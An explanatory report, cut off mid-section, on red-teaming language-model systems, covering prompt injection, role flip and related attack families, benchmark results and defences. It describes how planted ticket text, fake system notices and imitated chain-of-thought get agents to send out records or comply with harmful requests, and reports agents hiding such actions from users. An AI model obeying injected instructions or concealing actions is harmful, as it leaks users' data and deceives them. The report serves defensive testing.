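# Six families of attack used in red teaming language-model systems, and how their variants are generated and reviewed

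## What does red teaming a language-model system test?

Red teaming tests a system by attacking it, with authorisation, to find and fix its weaknesses. The practice dates from the 1960s, when the United States military ran Cold War simulations in which a red team played the adversary. Security engineers later applied it to computer networks and, more recently, to large language models, the programs that produce chatbots' text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Verma, Krishna and colleagues (2025) trace this history in *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)*. They compare a benchmark to a suite of existing tests that software engineers rerun after every change, and red teaming to hunting for new bugs and writing the tests that catch them.

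Attacks on a language-model system consist mostly of text. A tester types a message, or edits a document that the system will later fetch, and checks what the target (the model or application under test) does next. Red teams sort these attacks into families to plan tests, vary them and compare results. This report covers six families: prompt injection, role flip, few-shot contamination, tool path abuse, retrieval taint and output laundering. All six depend on how an application passes text to its model.

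### How an application assembles its context

In a hypothetical example, a company's employees type questions to a help-desk assistant. The assistant can search an index of the company's manuals and policies, read and update support tickets through a ticket tool, and send messages through an e-mail tool.

The context is all the text that the model reads before it answers. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, a study of how attackers build prompt injections, write it as

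C = (s, u, d)

where s is the system prompt, u the user message and d the data. The system prompt holds the developer's standing instructions. At the help desk it might tell the model to answer questions about company equipment, to use the tools only on behalf of the employee who is asking, and to keep other people's tickets private. The user message is whatever the employee types. The data include retrieved documents, tool results, web pages and notes that the system keeps from earlier sessions.

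Suppose an employee asks how to reset a password and whether ticket 118 is still open. The application searches the index for passages that match the question and copies the best ones into the context before the model answers, a process called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The model then writes a request to the ticket tool. The application runs the tool, appends the result to the conversation and calls the model again, repeating this loop until the model marks its turn as finished. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for model behaviour, describes the same loop. A language model that acts through tools over several steps is called an agent.

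By now the context contains the system prompt, the question, some manual pages, a tool request and a ticket. The model receives all of it as one sequence of tokens, which are words and word fragments. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) starts its account of injection from this fact, and includes the model's own reasoning in the same sequence. A sentence in a ticket therefore enters the model by the same route as a sentence from the developer.

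The formula omits the assistant's own earlier turns, which also go back into the context. These turns can be fabricated too, because OpenAI lets developers submit "assistant" messages that no model generated. Role flip and few-shot contamination, discussed later, use fabricated history of this kind.

### Roles and the instruction hierarchy

Chat systems give each message a role, which marks it as coming from the system, the user, the assistant or a tool. The application writes these labels into the stream as special tokens. A role also carries privilege, which *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) defines as an instruction's level of authority over the model's behaviour, based on how much the designer trusts its source.

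Wallace, Xiao and colleagues proposed the ranking in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They argued that the models of the time often gave a developer's instructions and a stranger's text the same priority, and compared this to a computer on which every program runs with the full powers of the operating system. Under their rule, the instruction hierarchy, text from a less trusted role must not override text from a more trusted one. System messages outrank user messages, and user messages outrank tool output. Lower-ranked instructions still count when they fit the higher ones. For example, a car-sales bot should switch to Spanish if the customer asks, but it should not sell a car for one dollar because the customer tells it to forget its instructions.

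OpenAI's own ranking has more levels. Fixed rules come first, then OpenAI's system messages, the application developer's messages, the user's messages, and finally default guidelines that context alone can override. (Most of the literature uses "system prompt" for the text that OpenAI calls a developer message.) OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives two examples. A user who asks for a roast generally gets one despite the default policy against abuse, but no user can override the rule against helping with a bomb.

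Tool outputs and quoted text have no authority in this scheme unless a higher-ranking instruction delegates some to them. For example, if the developer's prompt at the help desk tells the model to follow the procedures in the company manuals, it delegates the developer's authority to whatever the index returns, including a page that someone has tampered with.

A role label also does not always match the origin of the text. In OpenAI's definition, the user role covers what end users type, but it can also hold any other data the model should see. A retrieved manual page may therefore have the same label as the employee's question. In the formula, the page belongs to d whatever its label, because d records where the text came from.

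Developers train models to follow the hierarchy, but training makes this only more likely, not certain. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on examples of conflicting instructions and reported a 63% improvement in defence against attempts to extract the system prompt. Robustness to jailbreaks, which they had left out of the training data, rose by over 30%. The tuned model also refused or ignored some harmless requests. OpenAI concedes that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" its specification. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes a typical failure, in which the model gives more weight to a user's request than to the system instruction that should take priority.

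### The model and the application around it

A red team can attack the model alone or the whole application. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), an account of Microsoft's work, distinguishes "models", which typically sit behind a cloud endpoint, from "systems", which are copilots, plug-ins and other products with a model built in. Attacks that work on the model alone may not work on the product. A team that tests only the model will also miss flaws in input filters, databases and other conventional parts.

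One of the Microsoft operations depended on testing the whole system. The testers used prompt injections in a language scarce in training data to learn the names of internal Python functions. They then used a second injection to make the system generate a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. Each step would have seemed minor in a test of the model alone.

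Testing the help desk's model on its own can show whether it writes text it should refuse. The test includes neither the ticket nor the e-mail tool, so it cannot show whether a sentence in a ticket triggers the tool or whether the tool will send mail outside the company. Often, another company hosts the model. Even when that company has tested its model well, the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) recommends testing the AI system as a whole.

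### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak gets a model to produce content that it was trained to refuse for safety reasons. A prompt injection uses an attacker's text to override the instructions of an application or its user. In a direct injection, the user types the attacking text, while in an indirect injection, a third party plants it in data that the system reads. Simon Willison (2024), a software developer and blogger, complained that people kept writing "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking.

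In one example of a pure jailbreak, a user opens a model with no system prompt and wraps a forbidden request in a sentimental story about a grandmother. Damianakis and Psounis use this case to mark the boundary, since the context contains no instruction for the story to override. An example of a pure injection is a help desk ticket containing a sentence that tells the assistant to mail a copy of the record to an address the employee never mentioned. Sending a ticket record is normal for a help desk and doesn't conflict with safety training, so only the application's rules forbid it.

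One example in the Japanese guide is both a direct injection and a jailbreak. A system prompt forbids phishing e-mails, and the user tells the model to ignore that text and write one. This is a direct injection because the message overrides the developer's instruction, and a jailbreak because it asks for something that safety training commonly covers.

Researchers differ on how to distinguish jailbreaks from injections. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* treats a jailbreak as another conflict between instructions, in which the user's request conflicts with a system instruction to be safe. Wallace and colleagues observe that jailbreaks often don't conflict with any earlier instruction. The distinction is still worth keeping in a test report because it affects who has to fix the problem. A jailbreak suggests a problem in the model's safety training, while an injection often also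 suggests one in the permissions and data flows that the application's developer controls.

### The six families

Damianakis and Psounis distinguish four properties of an attack that test reports tend to conflate. *Delivery* is how the text reaches the model, for example through the chat window or a retrieved page. *Construction* is how the attacker builds the text to make the model comply, apart from the request it carries. If the same sentence appears in a ticket and in a manual page, the construction is the same but the delivery differs. The *goal* is what the attacker wants the system to do. The *search method* is how the attacker found the text, whether by hand, by asking another model for variants or by numerical optimisation.

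The names of the six families are working labels. The field has no standard set, and they do not all describe the same property.

| Family | Definition | What the name picks out |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Attacker text in the user message or the data overrides the instructions of the application or its user. | Effect |
| Role flip | Attacker text imitates a more trusted speaker, such as the system prompt, or the model's own earlier words. | Construction |
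| Few-shot contamination | Planted examples ("shots") set a pattern that the model then continues. | Construction |
| Tool path abuse | Attacker text leads an agent to use its legitimate tools for actions that nobody with authority requested. | Effect |
| Retrieval taint | An attacker writes or alters a document so that the search step carries it into the context. | Entry point |
| Output laundering | Harmful or stolen content leaves the system in a form that filters and readers take for ordinary output. | Effect |

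One attack can therefore belong to several families. For example, a tester might add a paragraph to a manual page, format it as a system notice, and use it to ask the model to e-mail a fake ticket record to a test mailbox. The altered page is retrieval taint, and the formatting is a role flip. The instruction is a prompt injection once it overrides the developer's, and the resulting e-mail is tool path abuse. A good test record lists all four because the system's owner could have stopped the attack at any of them.

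### Deciding whether an attack worked

Each help-desk test tries to make the assistant do something harmless, either write a marker word (a nonsense string with no other reason to appear) or send a fake record to a test mailbox. Getting the assistant to write the marker word proves less, because a model may print an odd word on request and still refuse to send out a record.

A judge, which can be a program or another model, decides whether the attack reached its goal. Programs that match keywords are easy to control but don't account for what a response means (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025, *Building Safe GenAI Applications*). Even a search for a marker word can count a failed attack as a success, because the marker also appears when the assistant quotes the suspicious ticket to warn the employee about it. Checking whether the record arrived in the test mailbox avoids this error.

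The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts, or of scenarios, in which the attack reached its goal. These two rates can differ widely. If a red team makes twenty attempts at each of ten help-desk scenarios and 30 of the 200 attempts succeed, the rate per attempt is 15%. If those 30 successes fall in six of the scenarios, 60% of scenarios have at least one success. A reported ASR is therefore of little use without its denominator.

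Red teams need to repeat each attack because a model can answer the same input differently each time. The Japan AI Safety Institute advises teams to set the success criteria, choose a number of repetitions that suits them, and log the test conditions. It also cautions that a red team has limited time and resources, so a real attacker may still succeed even if every attack in the test fails.

### Conditions of authorised testing

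Without the owner's consent, the same actions would be an attack in the ordinary sense. Testers need permission before they start, preferably in writing, that states the target, the permitted methods and the dates. If another company hosts the model or the mail service, the permission also has to cover that company's systems.

The second condition is that tests are isolated from the live system. The Japan AI Safety Institute distinguishes between the development environment, a staging environment that reproduces live conditions for testing, and the live environment. Help-desk tests belong in staging, with the e-mail tool connected only to the test mailbox. OpenAI lists sending an e-mail and deleting a file among the tool actions that are difficult or impossible to reverse, and a successful test may cause one. However, if a filter or permission in staging differs from the live system, the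 difference can hide a weakness or create one that employees would never encounter.

Testers also need fake data. If the index and the tickets contain real records, a successful attack exposes a real person's data, and the test logs then keep a copy. If each fake record contains a unique string, testers can also trace which one leaked.

Finally, the team reports its findings to the system's owner in enough detail for the owner to repeat the attack. Under the Japanese guide, teams confirm the escalation route before testing begins, so that a serious finding does not wait for the final report. Minor findings belong in the report too, because a leaked detail about the system's internal workings may be harmless by itself but still help an attacker with the next step. At Microsoft, the red team identifies the risks, and the product teams, which have the resources, develop the fixes.

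## How does prompt injection work?

A prompt injection succeeds when a model acts on an attacker's text as if the developer or the user had written it. In the earliest attacks, the attacker was the user. In 2022, Perez and Ribeiro described two such attacks: goal hijacking, in which a message replaces the application's task with another, and prompt leaking, in which it makes the model print the developer's prompt. For example, a user of a translation app might submit a sentence telling the model to stop translating and print a marker word. If the app prints the word, the user has hijacked its goal. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues, 2026) credits Perez and Ribeiro with showing that a plain request to ignore earlier directions could be enough.

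Someone who hijacks a translation app mostly affects their own session. Greshake and colleagues (2023) showed that an attacker could also affect other people's sessions by placing instructions in outside content, such as a web page, that the application later reads. This is called indirect injection, and its victim is a user who typed nothing unusual.

Vendors have since confirmed working injections in commercial products. Damianakis and Psounis list one that took data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot without a click from the victim, one that ran code through GitHub Copilot, and one that took over an account through an AI browser. They also cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found more than 12,000 injections. Google measured a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026.

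### One injection at the help desk

Suppose anyone can open a help-desk ticket by e-mail. The tester wants to make the assistant send a fake ticket record to the test mailbox.

1. The tester, playing an outside customer, opens a ticket about a broken printer. Below the description, a sentence asks for a copy of the record to go to the test mailbox. The tester never sees the system prompt and never talks to the assistant.
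2. Nothing happens until an employee asks the assistant to summarise the day's open tickets. The assistant calls the ticket tool, and the application adds the tickets to the context, including the tester's sentence.
3. The model produces its next output from the whole context, which now contains a request from the employee and a request from the tester. If the model acts on the tester's request, it writes a call to the e-mail tool.
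4. The application runs that call as it would run any other, and the record goes out. The model then writes the summary, which may not mention the e-mail.

The employee made no mistake, and the application's code did what its developer intended. Only the third step went wrong. Even so, an e-mail tool that could send messages only to employees would have stopped the attack at the fourth step.

*AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a paper on automated red teaming, breaks the third step into a sequence of decisions. The model reads the text, attributes it to a source, decides whether it is an instruction and how it ranks, weighs the reasons to comply, judges the request in context, and chooses a form of response. The paper presents this sequence as a simplification and does not claim that a model's layers work in that order. The sequence is useful to a tester because an attacker only has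 to sway one of the decisions. If the sentence in the ticket looks like a system notice, the model may attribute it to the wrong source, which is the role confusion that role flip relies on. If the sentence claims that the printer warranty requires a copy of the record, it gives the model a reason to comply.

### Why models fail to separate instructions from data

Prompt injection takes its name from SQL injection, an older attack on databases. SQL is the language programs use to write database commands. A carelessly written program builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, such as a surname. A visitor can then type a quotation mark, which the database treats as the end of the surname, followed by a command of their own, and the database runs both commands.

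Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query. The program first sends the command with an empty slot for the surname, and the database works out the command's structure. The program then sends the surname separately to fill the slot. Because the structure is already fixed, no character in the surname can change what the command does.

Language models have no such slot, because instructions, data and role markers all share one sequence of tokens. An application can strip forged markers out of a ticket, which is roughly like blocking the stray quotation mark, but the model still processes the ticket's words in the same way as the developer's. Damianakis and Psounis trace both the usefulness of language models and this weakness to the design choice that any token in the context can in principle influence the next action.

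Ordinary language makes the problem harder. A database can separate a command from a surname once the query's structure is fixed, but nothing in a sentence marks it as a command or as data. Some instructions in the data are also legitimate. The assistant should pass on a manual's instruction to "hold the power button for ten seconds" to the employee, and its summary of a ticket should include a request like "Please call me after three." The employee might even ask the assistant to do whatever the ticket says. A filter that removed every instruction from the data would remove much of what the help desk needs, so the model has to judge who is asking and whether that person has the authority.

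Damianakis and Psounis state the attacker's problem formally. The attacker looks for a text x that achieves

sup over x ∈ Vᵏ of Pr[J(R, O) = true], where R ~ M(T(C, x))

V is the model's vocabulary and Vᵏ is the set of all texts k tokens long. T places x in the user message or the data of the context C, M is the model, and R is its response, which varies from run to run. J is a judge that decides whether R meets the attacker's objective O. The supremum is the highest success probability that any text can reach or approach. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10²⁵⁰ texts of 50 tokens, so no developer can test them all. A parameterised query prevents the equivalent attack on a database by design, but training a model lowers the probability of success for texts that resemble the training examples, with no guarantee about the others.

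### How AgentDojo tests for injection

AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, tests agents in simulated workplaces such as a bank or an office. Each test pairs a user task, which is ordinary work, with an injection task, which is what the attacker wants. The benchmark plants the injection in data that the agent reads while doing the user task. At the help desk, the user task might be to summarise the open tickets and the injection task to send the fake record to the test mailbox.

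After the run, a program checks the simulated environment to see whether the attacker's goal was met. In the help desk example, it would check the test mailbox. One user task can be paired with several injection tasks. *IPI-proxy* (2026), which describes a tool for testing web-browsing agents, reports that AgentDojo's 97 tasks produce 629 security test cases.

The original AgentDojo benchmark uses a small set of fixed attack texts, and their phrasing alone has a large effect on the success rate. In *AUTOPI*, Damianakis and Psounis replaced these texts with an attacker model that writes an injection for each scenario and revises it after a failure. It succeeded in more than 70% of the AgentDojo scenarios against Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, a small commercial model from Anthropic, none of the four adaptive attackers they compared succeeded in more than 6.2%.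 Reports of AgentDojo scores therefore need to name both the attack method and the model.

### The competition behind IPI Arena

Human attackers provide another check. Gray Swan AI, a security firm, ran a public competition called the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena with several AI developers and British and US government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Over three weeks, 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models.

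The organisers wrote 41 scenarios: 18 for agents that call tools, 15 for coding agents, and 8 for agents that operate a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Each began with a prepared conversation in which a user had made an ordinary request. The attacker could fill one gap in one piece of outside data. In one scenario, the user asks for urgent e-mails and the attacker controls part of a marketing e-mail. The attacker has to make the agent mark an e-mail about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

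That scenario shows the competition's unusual requirement of concealment. Users tend to see only an agent's final answer, so most attacks had to cause the harmful action and leave no trace in the answer. A program checked the tool calls, and a model scored the answer from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria. Thirty-two scenarios used both checks, seven used only the program, and two used only the model.

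Participants' attacks succeeded against every model, 8,648 times in all, or in about 3.2% of attempts. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at least once in all 37. Attacks succeeded most often in tool-calling scenarios (4.8% of attempts), followed by computer use (3.1%) and coding (2.5%).

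The concealment rule makes these rates lower than the rates of harmful actions. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the attacker's action in about 16% of attempts, and its answer also passed the concealment check in about half of those cases. For Opus 4.5, about a quarter passed. A help-desk owner who cares about leaked records, whether or not the employee notices, should expect a higher rate of incidents than the headline rates.

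Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had originally worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had originally worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, succeeded on Opus 4.5. A red team that collects its attacks on a weak model will therefore learn little about a strong one. Some attacks also needed hardly any changes between uses. One participant's template, which presented the conversation as a simulation with a control panel, produced 63 near-identical successes across 21 scenarios and nine models.

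Unlike a stranger writing to a help desk, the attackers could read the whole prepared conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their success rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn. That term is too strong, because a more skilled attacker with the same access could do better, and a few skilled participants already contributed a disproportionate share of the successes. Successes also kept rising roughly in line with attempts for every model, so the participants had not run out of working attacks when the competition closed. Most of the models ran with extended reasoning switched off, which may have affected the results.

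### Results for current frontier models

The models in the competition are now at least one generation old. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, and its *System Card* (2026) claims that the model performs similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection evaluation included. The launch post, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), calls the model more resistant than Opus 5. The figures for Opus 5, released two months earlier, are therefore a reasonable reference point.

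Those figures come from a Gray Swan benchmark of indirect injections, reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces the passage. With one attempt, attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 0.5% against its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The table gives the probability of at least one success within 15 attempts.

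| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 20.8% |

Anthropic published the competitors' figures along with its own, so a comparison by a party with no model in the table would be stronger evidence.

Results also depend on where the agent works and what software surrounds it. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports from the Opus 4.8 card that 31.5% of individual attempts against the model in a browser succeeded with extended reasoning on and without Anthropic's added safeguards, down from 50.7% for the older Sonnet 4.6. With the safeguards, the rate fell to 0.5%. Most of that protection came from software around the model, so a company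 that builds its own help desk on the same model would have to supply an equivalent. For Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software.

Earlier cards show how much the number of attempts matters. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, the attack success rate was 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% for 200. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates against Opus 4.5 of 4.7% for one very strong attack, 33.6% for ten attempts and 63% for a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of a hundred would succeed about 99% of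 the time. The actual rate is lower, which suggests that attacks nearly always fail in some scenarios and succeed quickly in others.

Other developers publish less comparable figures. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 reports a robustness score against known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services, and VentureBeat found no other injection test in it. Damianakis and Psounis quote a warning in Anthropic's Opus 5.5 card that fixed sets of known attacks "can provide a false sense of security". They also cite a Google DeepMind report in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 150 adaptive attempts in 60% of tool-use scenarios. When the attacker used only fabricated conversation turns, a form of role flip, the model held out in just 36%, so the general attacker had evidently missed openings that the narrower one found.

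### Text that a user pastes

The summary of the Opus 5.5 card also warns that the model is more likely than previous ones to follow some malicious instructions. According to Damianakis and Psounis, Anthropic reports that training the model to recognise injections in tool results made early snapshots more likely to follow instructions in text that a user pastes. The released model also needs some care with pasted text, because Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, lists the handling of such text among the behaviours that differ from Opus 5.

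A plausible explanation is that the model learned a shortcut. If every injection in the training data sits in a tool result, the model can do well by ignoring instructions in tool results and following any in the user's turn. But a user's turn often includes text written by other people. For example, an employee may paste a customer's e-mail into the chat and ask for a reply, which makes any instruction planted in the e-mail part of the user's turn. A help-desk red team should test the same planted instruction both in a ticket that the assistant fetches and in text that the employee pastes.

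### Training the model and marking the text

Developers have two main ways to make the model itself more resistant. They can train it to ignore injected instructions, or they can mark untrusted text so that the model recognises it.

Wallace and colleagues' instruction hierarchy training relies on the model to identify where each piece of text came from and whether it conflicts with anything, and the model can get either wrong.

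StruQ, which Chen and colleagues published in 2025, comes closer to the parameterised query. The application puts instructions and data in separate fields, with reserved tokens as boundaries, and deletes those tokens from the data so that an attacker cannot forge a boundary. The developers then fine-tune the model on examples in which the data field contains an instruction and the correct response ignores it. The boundary holds by design, but whether the model ignores a persuasive instruction in the data field still depends on what it learned. A company that rents a model from another provider may also be unable to retrain it.

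SecAlign, a later method from the same line of work, trains a model on pairs of answers to the same injected prompt, making the answer that follows the legitimate instruction more likely relative to the one that follows the injection. Its developers trained on two simple types of attack and reported that the resistance carried over to stronger ones. Damianakis and Psounis point out that adaptive attackers later broke SecAlign's successor, Meta-SecAlign. Participants in the IPI Arena competition also broke it.

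Training on a narrow set of attacks can even make a model more vulnerable to others. Damianakis and Psounis describe an experiment by He and colleagues (2026), who added machine-generated attacks, clustered around two templates, to a model's training data. Afterwards, the success rate of a family of attacks absent from the training rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. This result and Anthropic's experience with pasted text are good reasons to retest old weaknesses after each round of training, since a fix for one kind of injection may have made another easier.

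Spotlighting, a technique from Microsoft, needs no retraining. The application alters untrusted text so that its origin stays visible throughout, for instance by inserting a special character between words or encoding the whole passage. The system prompt includes a rule that the model must never obey text in that form. The application has to know which text is untrusted, and it may not know this when an employee pastes in an e-mail. The model also has to follow the rule about marked text, which an attacker can try to override with an injection. In tests with a red-teaming system called ASPIRE, which Damianakis and Psounis cite, spotlighting removed 7.3% of the distinct vulnerabilities and did not reduce the number of attack methods that worked.

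Some developers add filters outside the model. Jaiswal and colleagues tested five lightweight defences of this general kind on ten small open models. The defences stopped simple attacks, but long prompts with elaborate reasoning consistently got past them.

### Can injection be eliminated?

OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has publicly taken a similar view. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian titled their 2026 paper *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*. Damianakis and Psounis describe broad agreement in the field that injection can be contained but, for practical purposes, not solved.

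The falling success rates are the main evidence on the other side. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeed against Anthropic's Opus 5 less than half as often as against Opus 4.8, and its browser agent withstood every attack in 129 scenarios. Google's models have also improved. When Dziemian and colleagues reran their collection of successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. That comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because people had developed some of the attacks against the older model and nobody had tailored any to the newer one.

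These results show that attacks have become harder and take more resources, but they don't rule out a successful attack. Even if the 129 browser scenarios were a random sample of everything the agent will meet, zero successes would be statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. Real attackers also look for scenarios where the agent is weak, and they keep trying. Prompt injection does not yet have a defence like the parameterised query, which blocks SQL injection even from inputs that nobody has thought of. Some system designs do give guarantees by restricting which actions and data flows untrusted text can influence, but Damianakis and Psounis note that the model in these designs still confuses instructions with data.

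The evidence therefore favours the containment view, though the falling rates still matter when deciding what an assistant may do. A 2% chance that an attack succeeds within 15 attempts is tolerable if the worst outcome is a stray marker word in a summary. It is much less tolerable at the help desk, where the assistant can read private tickets, takes in text from strangers and can send e-mail. Practitioners generally assume that the model's behaviour alone cannot make an agent with that combination safe.

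## How does text pose as another speaker (role flip)?

Role flip is text that makes the model misidentify who is speaking or which role the model is playing. For example, a stranger may put a request for a copy of the record in a ticket. The model is much more likely to act on that request if it treats it as coming from the employee or as a conclusion from its own reasoning.

Role flip takes four forms, which require different kinds of access.

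| Form | What it looks like at the help desk | What the attacker has to control |
|---|---|---|
| Imitated role | Part of a ticket reads like a system notice, an employee's request or the model's own reasoning. | Any text the model reads |
| Invented turns | The context contains earlier exchanges that never took place. | Any text the model reads, or the message history |
| Prefilled answer | The assistant's reply already begins with words the attacker chose. | The request that the application sends to the model |
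| Persona | A message gives the assistant another character to play, with other rules. | Usually the user's message |

Damianakis and Psounis divide these forms among several classes. They count fake role labels and invented turns as structural spoofing, personas as scenario framing, and a dictated opening as output coercion. A claim of authority in ordinary prose, such as a ticket whose author says they run the IT department, counts as social engineering.

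The phrase "role flipping" also has an older meaning that involves no attacker. In *CAMEL*, Li, Hammoud and colleagues (2023) had two language-model agents cooperate on tasks such as programming a trading bot. One agent gave instructions and the other carried them out, but sometimes the second began instructing the first. Li and colleagues added the line "Never flip roles!" to both agents' prompts.

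### How role probes work

In earlier studies, moving instructions from one role to another often left the model's output unchanged. The model might not have detected the role, or it might have detected it but not applied the priority order among roles. The output looks the same in both cases, so Ye and colleagues examined the model's internal states.

At each layer, a model represents every token as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A probe is a simple classifier that reads one property from those numbers. Ye and colleagues' role probes estimate the probability that a token belongs to the system, the user, the assistant, a tool or the model's own reasoning. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought (CoT) before they answer, and this text has a role of its own. The probability of that role is the token's CoTness:

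CoTness(t) = P(CoT | hₜ)

where hₜ is the hidden state of token t. Userness and Toolness are the same measure for the user and tool roles.

Ye and colleagues trained these probes on neutral passages from web collections, putting each passage under every role label in turn. Because the words were identical in every copy, a probe could learn only the trace that the label leaves in the hidden states. In ordinary conversations, text with a user label also sounds like a user, and text with a reasoning label also sounds like reasoning, so a probe could score well by detecting style alone. The researchers also matched the position of the passages so that the probe could not use distance from the start of the text as a clue.

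### Style against labels

Ye and colleagues first applied the probes to a short conversation with gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's open-weight model, about growing tomatoes. The model's reasoning averaged 85% CoTness with correct labels and 83% with all labels removed. When they labelled the entire conversation as user text, the reasoning still averaged 85% CoTness and only 2% Userness.

Ye and colleagues ran a larger test on 200 real conversations, using four open-weight models: gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron-3-Nano and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They relabelled the users' messages as tool output, which reproduces the situation in an indirect injection. The messages still averaged 76% to 88% Userness, and Toolness stayed below 20% in every model.

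For the system role, position had a stronger effect than the label. In gpt-oss-20b, unlabelled text at the start of the context registered as system text, while a correctly labelled system prompt that began 100 tokens into the context registered at only about 5%.

These measurements show that style and labels have overlapping effects on the hidden states, but they alone don't prove that a model mistakes imitated reasoning for its own. A model could encode that a passage reads like reasoning and still treat it as someone else's text, so testing the claim also requires evidence of how the model behaves under attack.

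### Attacks that imitate the model's reasoning

Ye and colleagues built an attack that adds imitated reasoning in favour of complying with a request. They tested it with 313 harmful requests on six OpenAI models that had performed well on standard safety tests. Without the imitated reasoning, the models complied with 0% to 4% of the requests. With it, the two gpt-oss models and o4-mini complied with more than 80%, and the three GPT-5 models with 17% to 52%.

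The agent test resembles the help desk more closely. An agent with command-line access had to summarise a web page containing hidden text that told it to send a file of secrets to an outside server. A standard injection, written as a user's command, succeeded in 0% to 2% of attempts on most models and 26% on gpt-oss-20b. Adding imitated reasoning raised the rate to 56–70% on every model. Each rate comes from 100 web pages, and the judge counted any attempt to send the file as a success, even if the upload failed.

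The style of the imitated reasoning affected success far more than the quality of its argument. Absurd grounds for compliance, such as the user wearing a green shirt, succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible grounds. When Ye and colleagues had another model reword the same arguments in ordinary prose, success fell from 61% to 10%. The rewording also lowered the planted text's average CoTness on gpt-oss-20b from 79% to 29%.

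They then checked whether the measured confusion predicts success for ordinary injections. They put one fixed command inside 212 different framings and made 1,000 attempts against gpt-oss-20b. Some framings used another chat model's message format, and others stated in plain words that the text came from the user. The injection succeeded in 2% of attempts in the group where the command had the lowest Userness, and in 70% in the group where it had the highest. Userness still predicted success after they controlled for the role claimed in the framing.

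An application can delete forged role markers from a ticket, but this doesn't remove plain-word framings, such as a sentence presented as coming from the employee, because they contain no markers.

Ye and colleagues conclude that role confusion causes injections to succeed. Their evidence is good but indirect, because every comparison changed the text. A stronger test would alter the internal role signal and keep the words the same. Rewording an argument can also change more than its style. This objection applies less to the 1,000 agent attempts, since the command was the same each time and only the text around it differed.

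### Which models the finding covers

The attack with imitated reasoning also worked on three models from other developers, with success rates of 92% on GLM-4.6, 84% on Kimi-K2-Instruct and 74% on MiniMax-M2. Ye and colleagues tested no model from Anthropic or Google. Their probes need access to hidden states, so they cover only the four open-weight models, which have roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters. The rise from 2% to 70% comes from gpt-oss-20b alone. Using role probes on current commercial models would require their developers' cooperation.

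Newer models may also behave differently. Ye and colleagues expect further training to teach models to flag this particular imitation, but they argue that such training mostly teaches models to recognise known attacks, and that models still don't track where text came from. Anthropic's difficulty with pasted text complicates this account, because a model that treats pasted text and tool results differently seems to be responding to the label or something closely tied to it.

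The most recent evidence is *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026), which reports that all the frontier models in its tests were highly susceptible to role spoofing. It suggests that this is because training doesn't force a model to learn the exact rule for identifying the speaker. In chat formats, only special tokens mark where a message begins, and a network with just two layers could identify the speaker by looking up the token that follows such a marker. But several less reliable rules also give the right answer on ordinary conversations. Judging by style, for example, would fail only when style and label disagree. If this explanation is right, training on conversations where they disagree should help.

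A help-desk team can check for this problem without a probe. It can plant the same harmless instruction in fake tickets as plain text, as a system notice and as an employee's request. If the model follows some versions much more often than others, it is probably using the wording to identify the source.

### Invented turns

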